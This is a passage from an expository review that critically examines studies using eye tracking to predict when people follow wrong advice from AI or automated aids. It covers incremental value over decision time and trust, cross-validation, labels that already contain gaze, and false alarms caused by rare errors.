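The clearest case of gaze outperforming a questionnaire is in Eisma's *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction* (2021, Delft University of Technology), which compared gaze with a test of situation awareness, or knowing what is going on around you and what is likely to happen next. In the usual test, the experimenter stops the task, blanks the screen and asks people what was on it.

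In the experiment used for this comparison, 86 students watched six dials and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. After each 90-second video, they drew every pointer's position on paper. Their awareness score was the share of pointers they placed on the correct side of the threshold. Their gaze score was the share of crossings for which they looked at the dial within half a second of the crossing.

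Across students, performance correlated at 0.78 with the gaze score and at 0.20 with the awareness score. Gaze alone accounts for 61 percent of the variance in performance, and awareness alone for 4 percent. A model with both scores must explain at least as much variance as gaze alone, so adding gaze to the awareness score raises the variance explained by at least 57 percentage points, regardless of how the two scores are correlated.

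The awareness test was a weak comparison, however. Students placed 57.7 percent of the pointers on the correct side, and guessing would have given 50 percent. If each student's 42 answers were independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points between students, and the actual figure was 8.6. Nearly four-fifths of the variance in awareness scores was therefore probably noise, which would keep the scores from correlating strongly with any other measure.

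Gaze also had an advantage because its half-second window extended to both sides of the crossing, so it included looks that came after the student had noticed the crossing. The gaze score was much better at ranking students than at predicting which crossings they would miss. Students missed 39 percent of the crossings they had looked at and 72 percent of those they had not, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65.

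The students had no automated aid, and nobody asked them about trust. The result shows that gaze can provide information that a questionnaire does not when the task consists almost entirely of looking at the right dial at the right moment. Eisma found gaze most informative in simple tasks like this one and cautions that recording eye movements does not by itself reveal a link with performance. In another of the dissertation's experiments, people searched for aircraft on collision courses, and those given an extra diagram looked less at other relevant parts of the display but detected more of the conflicts. A model that treated less looking at those parts as a sign of coming errors would have wrongly predicted that the diagram group would do worse.

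### What decision time already contains

Decision time is a tougher competitor than trust because it includes the time a person spends looking at the source data:

decision time = dwell time on the source data + dwell time on the advice + everything else

People who spend longer on the source data also take longer to decide, unless they save the time elsewhere. If dwell time on the source data varies between people with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, and the rest of the decision time varies independently with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, then total decision time has a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²), or 5 seconds, and correlates with dwell time at 4/5, or 0.80.

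Now suppose that dwell time correlates with errors at −0.30 and decision time at −0.28. A researcher who published only the first figure would seem to have found a useful predictor. But the partial correlation of gaze, with decision time already known, is

(−0.30 − (−0.28 × 0.80)) / √((1 − 0.28²) × (1 − 0.80²)) = −0.13

Adding gaze to decision time raises the explained variance from 7.8 to 9.4 percent. If half of the people erred, the AUC would rise from about 0.66 to 0.68. In the earlier example with trust, gaze had the same correlation with errors but raised the explained variance to 14.0 percent. Gaze added less here only because it overlapped more with decision time than with trust.

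Such a small gain is also hard to detect. A study needs about 85 people to detect a correlation of −0.30 reliably but about 450 to detect a partial correlation of −0.13. Most of the experiments on gaze and errors had fewer than 100 participants.

In the experiment on classifying aircraft by threat level, the link between eye measures and decision time was equivalent to a correlation of 0.88, so much of what the eye tracker recorded reflected how long people took.

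Gaze can add more if it records where the time went. Suppose two people each take 20 seconds to accept a diagnosis. One spends 15 seconds on the readings and 5 on the advice, and the other does the reverse. Their decision times are the same, but only the first examined the source data for long. Coverage of the necessary readings and time per reading are therefore more likely to add information than total dwell time, which nearly duplicates decision time. These two measures revealed differences between students in the AutoCAMS experiments.

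Whether to adjust for decision time depends on the study's purpose. Adjusting is right for predicting errors, because eye tracking is useful only if it adds information that decision time doesn't provide. But it can mislead when the purpose is to find out whether checking prevents errors. Checking takes time, so comparing only people with equal decision times removes part of the difference between those who checked and those who did not. Gaze may then add nothing to the prediction even though looking at the source data prevents errors.

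Omission errors have no decision time to compare with gaze, because the person never responds. Researchers can use response times to earlier events instead, but these may reflect general quickness more than attention to the source data.

### How to test for incremental value

The proper test compares two nested models, so called because the larger one contains everything in the smaller one. For commission errors they could be:

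- base model: log odds of an error = a + b₁ × difficulty + b₂ × trust + b₃ × decision time
- full model: the same terms, plus b₄ × gaze

Both models have to use the same failures by the same people. Eye tracking often doesn't work for some participants. If the base model includes those people and the full model does not, the difference between the models could come from leaving them out.

Both models should include case difficulty because hard cases lengthen looking and decision time and also cause errors. A good measure of difficulty is the error rate of a separate group working on the same cases without the aid. If every participant meets the same single failure, difficulty is constant and the models can omit it.

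The trust rating has to come before the failure. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants rate their trust after each problem, and the researchers test whether the rating predicts how participants treat the AI's advice on the next one. They look at whether people switch to the AI's answer after first choosing a different one, which excludes agreement that would have happened anyway. Adding an eye tracker would supply all the measures for the nested models. Frequent ratings may make people think harder about the aid, though, so some participants should do the task without giving ratings.

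If trust is measured poorly, gaze can seem to affect errors even when it is only a sign of trust. Suppose that errors depend only on trust, with a correlation of 0.40, and that gaze correlates with trust at −0.40 but has no effect of its own. If the questionnaire measured trust perfectly, gaze would add nothing to the prediction of errors. But in the Rejc study, the internal consistency of the trust scale before the first task was only 0.57. At that reliability, gaze would have a partial correlation of about −0.08 with errors, because it would capture some of the trust that the questionnaire missed. Gaze would therefore improve prediction, but a researcher could wrongly conclude that looking itself affects errors.

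Finally, the researcher should test both models on people whose data were not used to fit them. Adding any measure to a model, even a random number, improves its fit to the data used to build it. With 18 people and a base model that explains 7.8 percent of the variance, a useless measure would on average appear to explain another 5.8 percentage points, more than three times the real gain of 1.6 points in the example with decision time. The researcher should leave out whole people rather than single decisions, because a model fitted to some of a person's decisions can use gaze to identify that person as error-prone without capturing any pattern that applies to a stranger.

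No study appears to have run this test in full. Foroughi and colleagues recorded gaze, reported trust and failure detection in the same 73 people, so their data could show whether gaze helps predict detection beyond reported trust, provided the analysis used trust ratings from before the failures. A sample of that size could reliably detect only a partial correlation of about 0.32 or more. The raw data from the Rejc study are public, but its 18 participants are too few for this test.

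Dissanayake and colleagues came closest to testing whether gaze adds anything to decision time, in an experiment on programmers that adjusted for time on the task. Their estimate for fixation rate was too uncertain to rule out either no added value or substantial added value, and their model did not include trust.

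## Predicting individual errors with trained models

A correlation between gaze and errors describes a group of people, but a system that warns someone about to follow wrong advice needs a prediction for each decision. Researchers have tried to make these predictions by training machine-learning models on past decisions to link gaze patterns with outcomes.

### How researchers build and test a model

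The researchers turn the recording of each decision into a row of numbers, called features. A row might contain 14 fixations on the source data, 5 fixations on the advice, 2.1 seconds before the first look at the advice and an average pupil diameter of 3.4 millimeters. They then give each row a label, such as 1 if the person made an error and 0 if not.

A learning algorithm fits the rule that best reproduces the labels from the features. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. A random forest combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person made fewer than five fixations on the source data. Both methods produce a score for each new decision. Researchers choose a cutoff above which the score triggers a warning. A lower cutoff catches more errors but causes more false alarms.

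As with nested models, researchers have to test the model on people who were not in the training data. In leave-one-person-out testing, they train the model on everyone except one person, predict that person's decisions and repeat this for each participant. They also have to choose the features using the training data alone. If they pick the features that best separate errors from correct decisions in the full data set, data from the people in the test have already influenced the model.

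Researchers have to compare a model trained on gaze with a guess that doesn't use gaze. If people are right 80 percent of the time, a model that always predicts "right" is 80 percent accurate, but its AUC is 0.5 and it never identifies an error.

### Predicting errors when the advice is wrong

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, had 54 people judge whether 12 factual claims were true or false. Every claim came with supporting evidence. Four had no AI advice, four had correct advice and four had wrong advice. For each claim, the researchers measured fixations, saccades, pupil size and time to first look, separately for the evidence, the advice and the rating panel. They trained seven types of model on these features and tested them with leave-one-person-out cross-validation.

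The only possible answers were "true" and "false", so anyone who answered wrongly after wrong advice had agreed with it. These errors therefore count as commission errors. People got 82 percent of these claims right, leaving about 39 errors in 216 decisions before the researchers removed trials with poor gaze data.

The wrong advice may have caused few of these errors. People were right 78 percent of the time without advice and 77 percent of the time with correct advice, and none of the differences was significant. The models may therefore have been predicting who would misjudge a claim even without the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance on AI, describes a design in which people answer both before and after they see the advice. This would distinguish errors caused by the advice from errors people would have made anyway.

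For the claims with wrong advice, always guessing that the person would be right gives an accuracy of about 82 percent. One gaze-only model, a support vector machine, had an accuracy of 83 percent and an AUC of 0.46. It probably never predicted an error. Its F1 score was 0.91, which is also the score for always guessing that the person would be right if people were right on 83 percent of the remaining trials.

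With 39 errors and 177 correct answers, random scores would produce an AUC between about 0.40 and 0.60 in 95 percent of experiments, so an AUC of 0.46 is no evidence that the model ranked people backward. Leave-one-person-out testing can also push the AUC slightly below 0.5. When researchers leave out someone who makes many errors, the remaining people have a lower error rate, so a model that has learned nothing useful predicts a slightly lower risk for that person than for everyone else.

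When the advice was wrong, the most accurate model was a neural network that used both gaze and personal traits. Its accuracy was 85 percent, three percentage points above guessing, a difference of six or seven decisions out of 216. Its AUC was only 0.58.

Across all 12 claims, gaze predicted errors to some extent. The best gaze-only AUC was 0.62, equivalent to a d of about 0.43, and with about 136 errors in 648 decisions, chance would seldom produce a value that high. The difficulty of the claims may explain part of this link. Some of the gaze data probably also came too late for a warning, from when people were rating their confidence and mental effort after deciding.

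Sun and colleagues also trained models on traits alone: demographics, experience with AI, knowledge of AI and a general tendency to trust technology. The trait data came from a questionnaire that participants filled in beforehand. The table gives the AUC for predicting whether an answer was right, with all 12 claims pooled.

| Type of model | Gaze alone | Traits alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
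| Support vector machine | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Extra trees | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| AdaBoost | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| XGBoost | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Neural network | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The questionnaire did at least as well as the eye tracker in every row. Adding gaze to traits raised the AUC for two types of model, left it unchanged for two and lowered it for three. The largest gain was 0.04, and picking the best of seven models exaggerates it. This comparison is close to a nested-model test of incremental value, but it used general trust in technology instead of trust in this AI and left out decision time.

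A person's traits are the same for all 12 claims, so they can help predict who will make more errors but not which of that person's answers will be wrong. Gaze could in principle predict both, but these results do not show how much of its AUC came from differences in a person's gaze between claims.

Judged by AUC, whether an answer was right was harder to predict than mental effort or confidence. The best gaze-only AUCs on the pooled claims were 0.62 for whether the answer was right, 0.67 for confidence and 0.69 for mental effort. The researchers instead conclude that eye tracking "can predict decision accuracy relatively reliably", and that mental effort and confidence are harder to predict. Right and wrong answers look easiest to predict by the percentage of correct predictions only because 79 percent of answers were right, so always guessing "right" scored 79 percent. The researchers had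 split the ratings of effort and confidence near the middle, where guessing scores much less.

Participants did fixate on the evidence more often when the advice was wrong than when it was right. But people who followed wrong advice and people who resisted it could both have looked more, in which case the extra fixations would not help predict errors.

Sun and colleagues recommend that models take account of whether the AI's advice is correct. That is useful for analyzing an experiment, but a system that could detect its own wrong advice could withdraw it and would not need to predict whether the user will follow it.

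### Predicting agreement instead of errors

Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, trained models on the data from Cao and Huang's puzzle experiment, in which 35 people filled in a grid with an AI's help. The models predicted the share of squares on which a person's final answer would match the AI's suggestion, using data from the first tenth of the time spent on a puzzle, then the first fifth, and so on. The researchers tested them on 90 puzzles solved by nine people who were not in the training data.

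The mean squared error for these nine people was 0.061 when the model had only background information about them. It fell to 0.050 with data from the first tenth of the puzzle and was still 0.049 at 40 percent. It dropped to 0.031 at the halfway point and 0.024 at the end. The square root of 0.031 is about 0.18, so the typical prediction halfway through was off by about 18 percentage points, or about three of the 16 squares.

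Gaze may have contributed little to what the researchers describe as reliable prediction halfway through the task. The model's error dropped at the halfway point, when they added the number of squares that already matched the AI's suggestion as a feature. This was by far the strongest predictor in the halfway model. One gaze feature, how often people shifted their eyes to the suggestion, made a significant but smaller contribution. Between 10 and 40 percent of the way through the task, the amount of gaze data quadrupled, but the model's error hardly changed.

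The first drop is also hard to attribute to gaze. The early models included the time spent so far as a fraction of the total time the person eventually took, which nobody knows until the puzzle is finished. The researchers had also chosen the features using all the trials, including those of the nine people in the test.

A second set of models predicted the share of time that people would spend looking at the suggestion. Their errors were much smaller, at 0.003 halfway through, but a small error was easier to achieve because this share varied much less than agreement did. The models also predicted this gaze measure using another one, eye movements to and from the suggestion.

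Cao and colleagues state that they predict reliance, not inappropriate reliance, but their data could support a model of harmful reliance. In 70 of 342 puzzles, the final answer was less accurate than the better of the person's own first half and the AI's suggestion. Those cases would make a better label than agreement, although they include people who rejected good advice as well as people who followed bad advice.

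Selim, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?*, tried to detect people's disagreement with an AI from their eyes and faces. Thirty people looked at 154 photographs with captions they believed came from an AI, and pressed a key to agree or disagree with each caption. Half the captions contained one wrong word, such as the name of a different fruit. The researchers recorded gaze 250 times a second and filmed participants' faces.

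They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of disagreements detected and the share of agreements recognized. Guessing scores 50 percent. On people outside the training data, the best gaze model scored 57.0 percent, with an AUC of 0.58. It detected about 65 percent of disagreements but mislabeled about 51 percent of agreements as disagreements. A model using only facial data scored 49.9 percent, and adding facial data to gaze in the initial experiments lowered the score from 55.1 to 51.8 percent. The researchers watched the videos and found that most participants kept a neutral expression throughout.

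Models trained separately for each person scored 68.4 percent, the figure in the paper's abstract. The researchers got this figure by trying nine combinations of features and time windows and keeping the best one for each person. Each combination, when applied to everyone, scored between 61.6 and 63.1 percent.

Much of the 6.4-point gain from using each person's best combination could be luck. Each person contributed about 136 usable trials, so chance would typically move a score of 62 percent by about 4 points. If all nine combinations were equally good and their chance errors were independent, the best would score about 6 points above the average. The combinations overlap, so luck probably explains somewhat less than that. Selim and colleagues' finding that each person's best combination was significantly better than the second best does not rule out luck, because the highest of nine scores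 exceeds the second highest even when the scores are random. A fair test would choose the combination on some of a person's trials and measure its accuracy on others.

Even a perfect detector of disagreement would miss most commission errors. A person who overlooks the wrong word agrees with the caption, so the detector would correctly report agreement and give no warning. The detector could help an AI learn that a user has noticed a mistake, which is the main use the researchers intend. The same data could be used to study errors, because the data set is public and participants misjudged about 11 percent of the captions. A researcher would train a model only on captions with a wrong word, to distinguish people who accepted them from people who did not.

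### When the label already contains gaze

According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the traditional definition of overreliance on AI is based on the outcome, so people over-rely when they follow incorrect advice. About 45 percent of the studies in that review use this definition. Other definitions also consider how people reached the decision. For example, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) includes instructions for finding overreliance in AI incident reports, and one criterion is that people trusted the system "without adequate verification or oversight".

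Including verification in the definition makes sense for some purposes, because someone who accepts 50 correct recommendations without checking any has made no error yet but may be at risk. But if researchers use gaze both to decide whether people verified and to predict the label, the model can predict the label accurately even when gaze is unrelated to errors.

Suppose people receive 100 wrong recommendations and follow 50. They look at the source data half of the time, whether or not they follow the advice, so looking predicts errors with an AUC of 0.5. Now suppose the researcher defines overreliance as following wrong advice without looking at the source data, which happens 25 times. A rule that flags every case where the person did not look catches all 25 and wrongly flags 25 of the other 75. Its AUC is 0.83 only because the definition of overreliance includes not looking.

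In *RelEYEance*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded eye movements in a drone-monitoring task in which an AI suggested alarms. Users had to decide quickly but could check each suggestion. The researchers found that gaze patterns related to checking distinguished appropriate reliance from over-reliance and under-reliance. They tested their gaze model in a second user study and report that it could reliably detect both kinds of inappropriate reliance while people worked.

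A second study is a stronger test of the model than splitting one data set, provided the researchers did not adjust the model to the new data. Whether the result shows that gaze can identify errors depends on how over-reliance was labeled. Wu and colleagues criticize judging reliance only by task outcomes, because this can overlook whether users properly checked the AI's messages. If their label includes checking as measured by gaze, some of the model's success follows from how the label was defined. If the label depends only on whether people accepted false alarms and rejected true ones, the second study is direct evidence that gaze can identify errors. Wu and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers can retrain the model with outcomes as the only label and see how well it still performs.

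Gaze was clearly part of the label in an air traffic control experiment. In *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025), 26 students watched a 50-minute recording of simulated air traffic. They counted aircraft and had to record 189 warnings, each shown for 10 seconds. The experiment is relevant to whether a model can recognize that someone looked without noticing, although missing a warning was not an omission error in the usual sense, because the system did flag each event.

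The researchers sorted the responses into four types:

- The student never fixated the warning (328 cases).
- The student fixated it but did not record it (109 cases).
- The student fixated it and recorded the wrong type of warning (95 cases).
- The student fixated it and recorded it correctly.

A random forest distinguished the four types with a precision of up to 80 percent, where precision is the share of cases assigned to a type that belonged to it. One of its features was the number of fixations on the warning, which is zero by definition for the first type. With equal numbers of each type, a rule that used only this feature to identify the first type and guessed among the other three would be right half of the time. The baseline for the model's 80 percent is therefore about 50 percent, not the 25 percent expected from guessing among all four types.

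The time window also partly revealed whether a student had recorded the warning. The researchers analyzed gaze only until the student recorded it, or for the full 10 seconds if the student did not. Students who recorded a warning also had to look across to the recording panel, which may be why their saccades were larger. A model could use these differences to tell that a student had responded, without detecting anything about the student's attention beforehand.

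The most informative comparison is between warnings that students fixated but missed and warnings they recorded correctly, because both categories require at least one fixation by definition. The number and total duration of fixations did not differ significantly between them. Students who missed the warning took longer to first look at it, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). Among fixated warnings, the amount of looking was therefore a weak indicator of who had noticed the warning.

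Li and colleagues also describe dividing the data into five parts for testing, but they do not mention keeping each student's data within one part. If they split students' data across parts, the model could have performed better by recognizing individual habits.

### How rare errors cause false alarms

Errors are usually much rarer than correct decisions, a problem known as class imbalance. Li and colleagues dealt with it by using about 100 errors and about 100 correct decisions. The students received 4,914 warnings and, if no data were lost, recorded about 4,382 of them correctly, but the model's data included only 109 of these correct responses.

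Balancing the data helps an algorithm learn what errors look like, but it makes the precision misleading. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of the 109 warnings that students looked at and missed, and mislabels 5 percent of correct responses as such misses. In the balanced data, it raises about 87 true alarms and 5 false ones, so about 94 percent of its alarms are right. The full data set has many more correct responses, so the same model raises about 219 false alarms along with the 87 true ones, and only 28 percent of its alarms are right.

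Balancing may also have distorted a figure from a related paper, *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, in which 109 of 312 detection failures were looked-but-failed-to-see errors. The balanced data here contain exactly 312 failures. If these are the same cases, the true share is 109 of 532, or about 20 percent, not 35 percent.

The problem is worse with a reliable aid. Suppose people accept 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A gaze-based flag catches 60 percent of the wrong ones and also fires on 30 percent of the rest:

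- true alarms: 0.60 × 20 = 12
- false alarms: 0.30 × 980 = 294
- share of alarms that are right: 12 / (12 + 294) = 3.9 percent

About 25 of every 26 alarms are false. People would soon learn to ignore them.

These detection rates are optimistic. If the scores for correct and wrong recommendations follow bell-shaped curves with the same spread, a model with an AUC of 0.66, the best that Sun and colleagues achieved, would have to flag about 37 percent of the correct recommendations to catch 60 percent of the wrong ones. Only 3 percent of its alarms would be right. For half of the alarms to be right at that detection rate, the model could flag no more than 12 of the 980 correct recommendations, which would require an AUC of about 0.96 under the same assumptions.

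Accuracy is a poor measure of whether such a flag is useful. A system that never fires is correct on 980 of the 1,000 recommendations (98 percent) but catches no errors. The flag that catches 12 errors is correct on only 698 (70 percent).

A flag that is usually wrong can still save effort if it is easy to respond to. Suppose a second check takes 20 seconds and always reveals an error. Checking all 1,000 recommendations takes about 17 minutes per error found. Checking only the 306 flagged ones takes 8.5 minutes per error found, but misses eight of the 20 errors. Using the flags this way might be worthwhile if the system quietly sends flagged cases to a colleague, but much less so if it interrupts a surgeon.

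Another way to reduce false alarms is to use the flag only where the aid is likely to be wrong. Cao and colleagues point to earlier work that used an AI's uncertainty to decide when to slow users down. Suppose the aid reports low confidence in 100 of the 1,000 recommendations, and these include 10 of the 20 wrong ones. If the flag works equally well on these cases, it raises 6 true alarms and 27 false ones, so 18 percent of its alarms are correct. Most of that improvement comes from the aid's confidence ratings, since 10 percent of the low-confidence recommendations are wrong even without the gaze data. The system would also miss the 10 wrong recommendations for which the aid reported higher confidence, and those may be the ones people are least likely to check.
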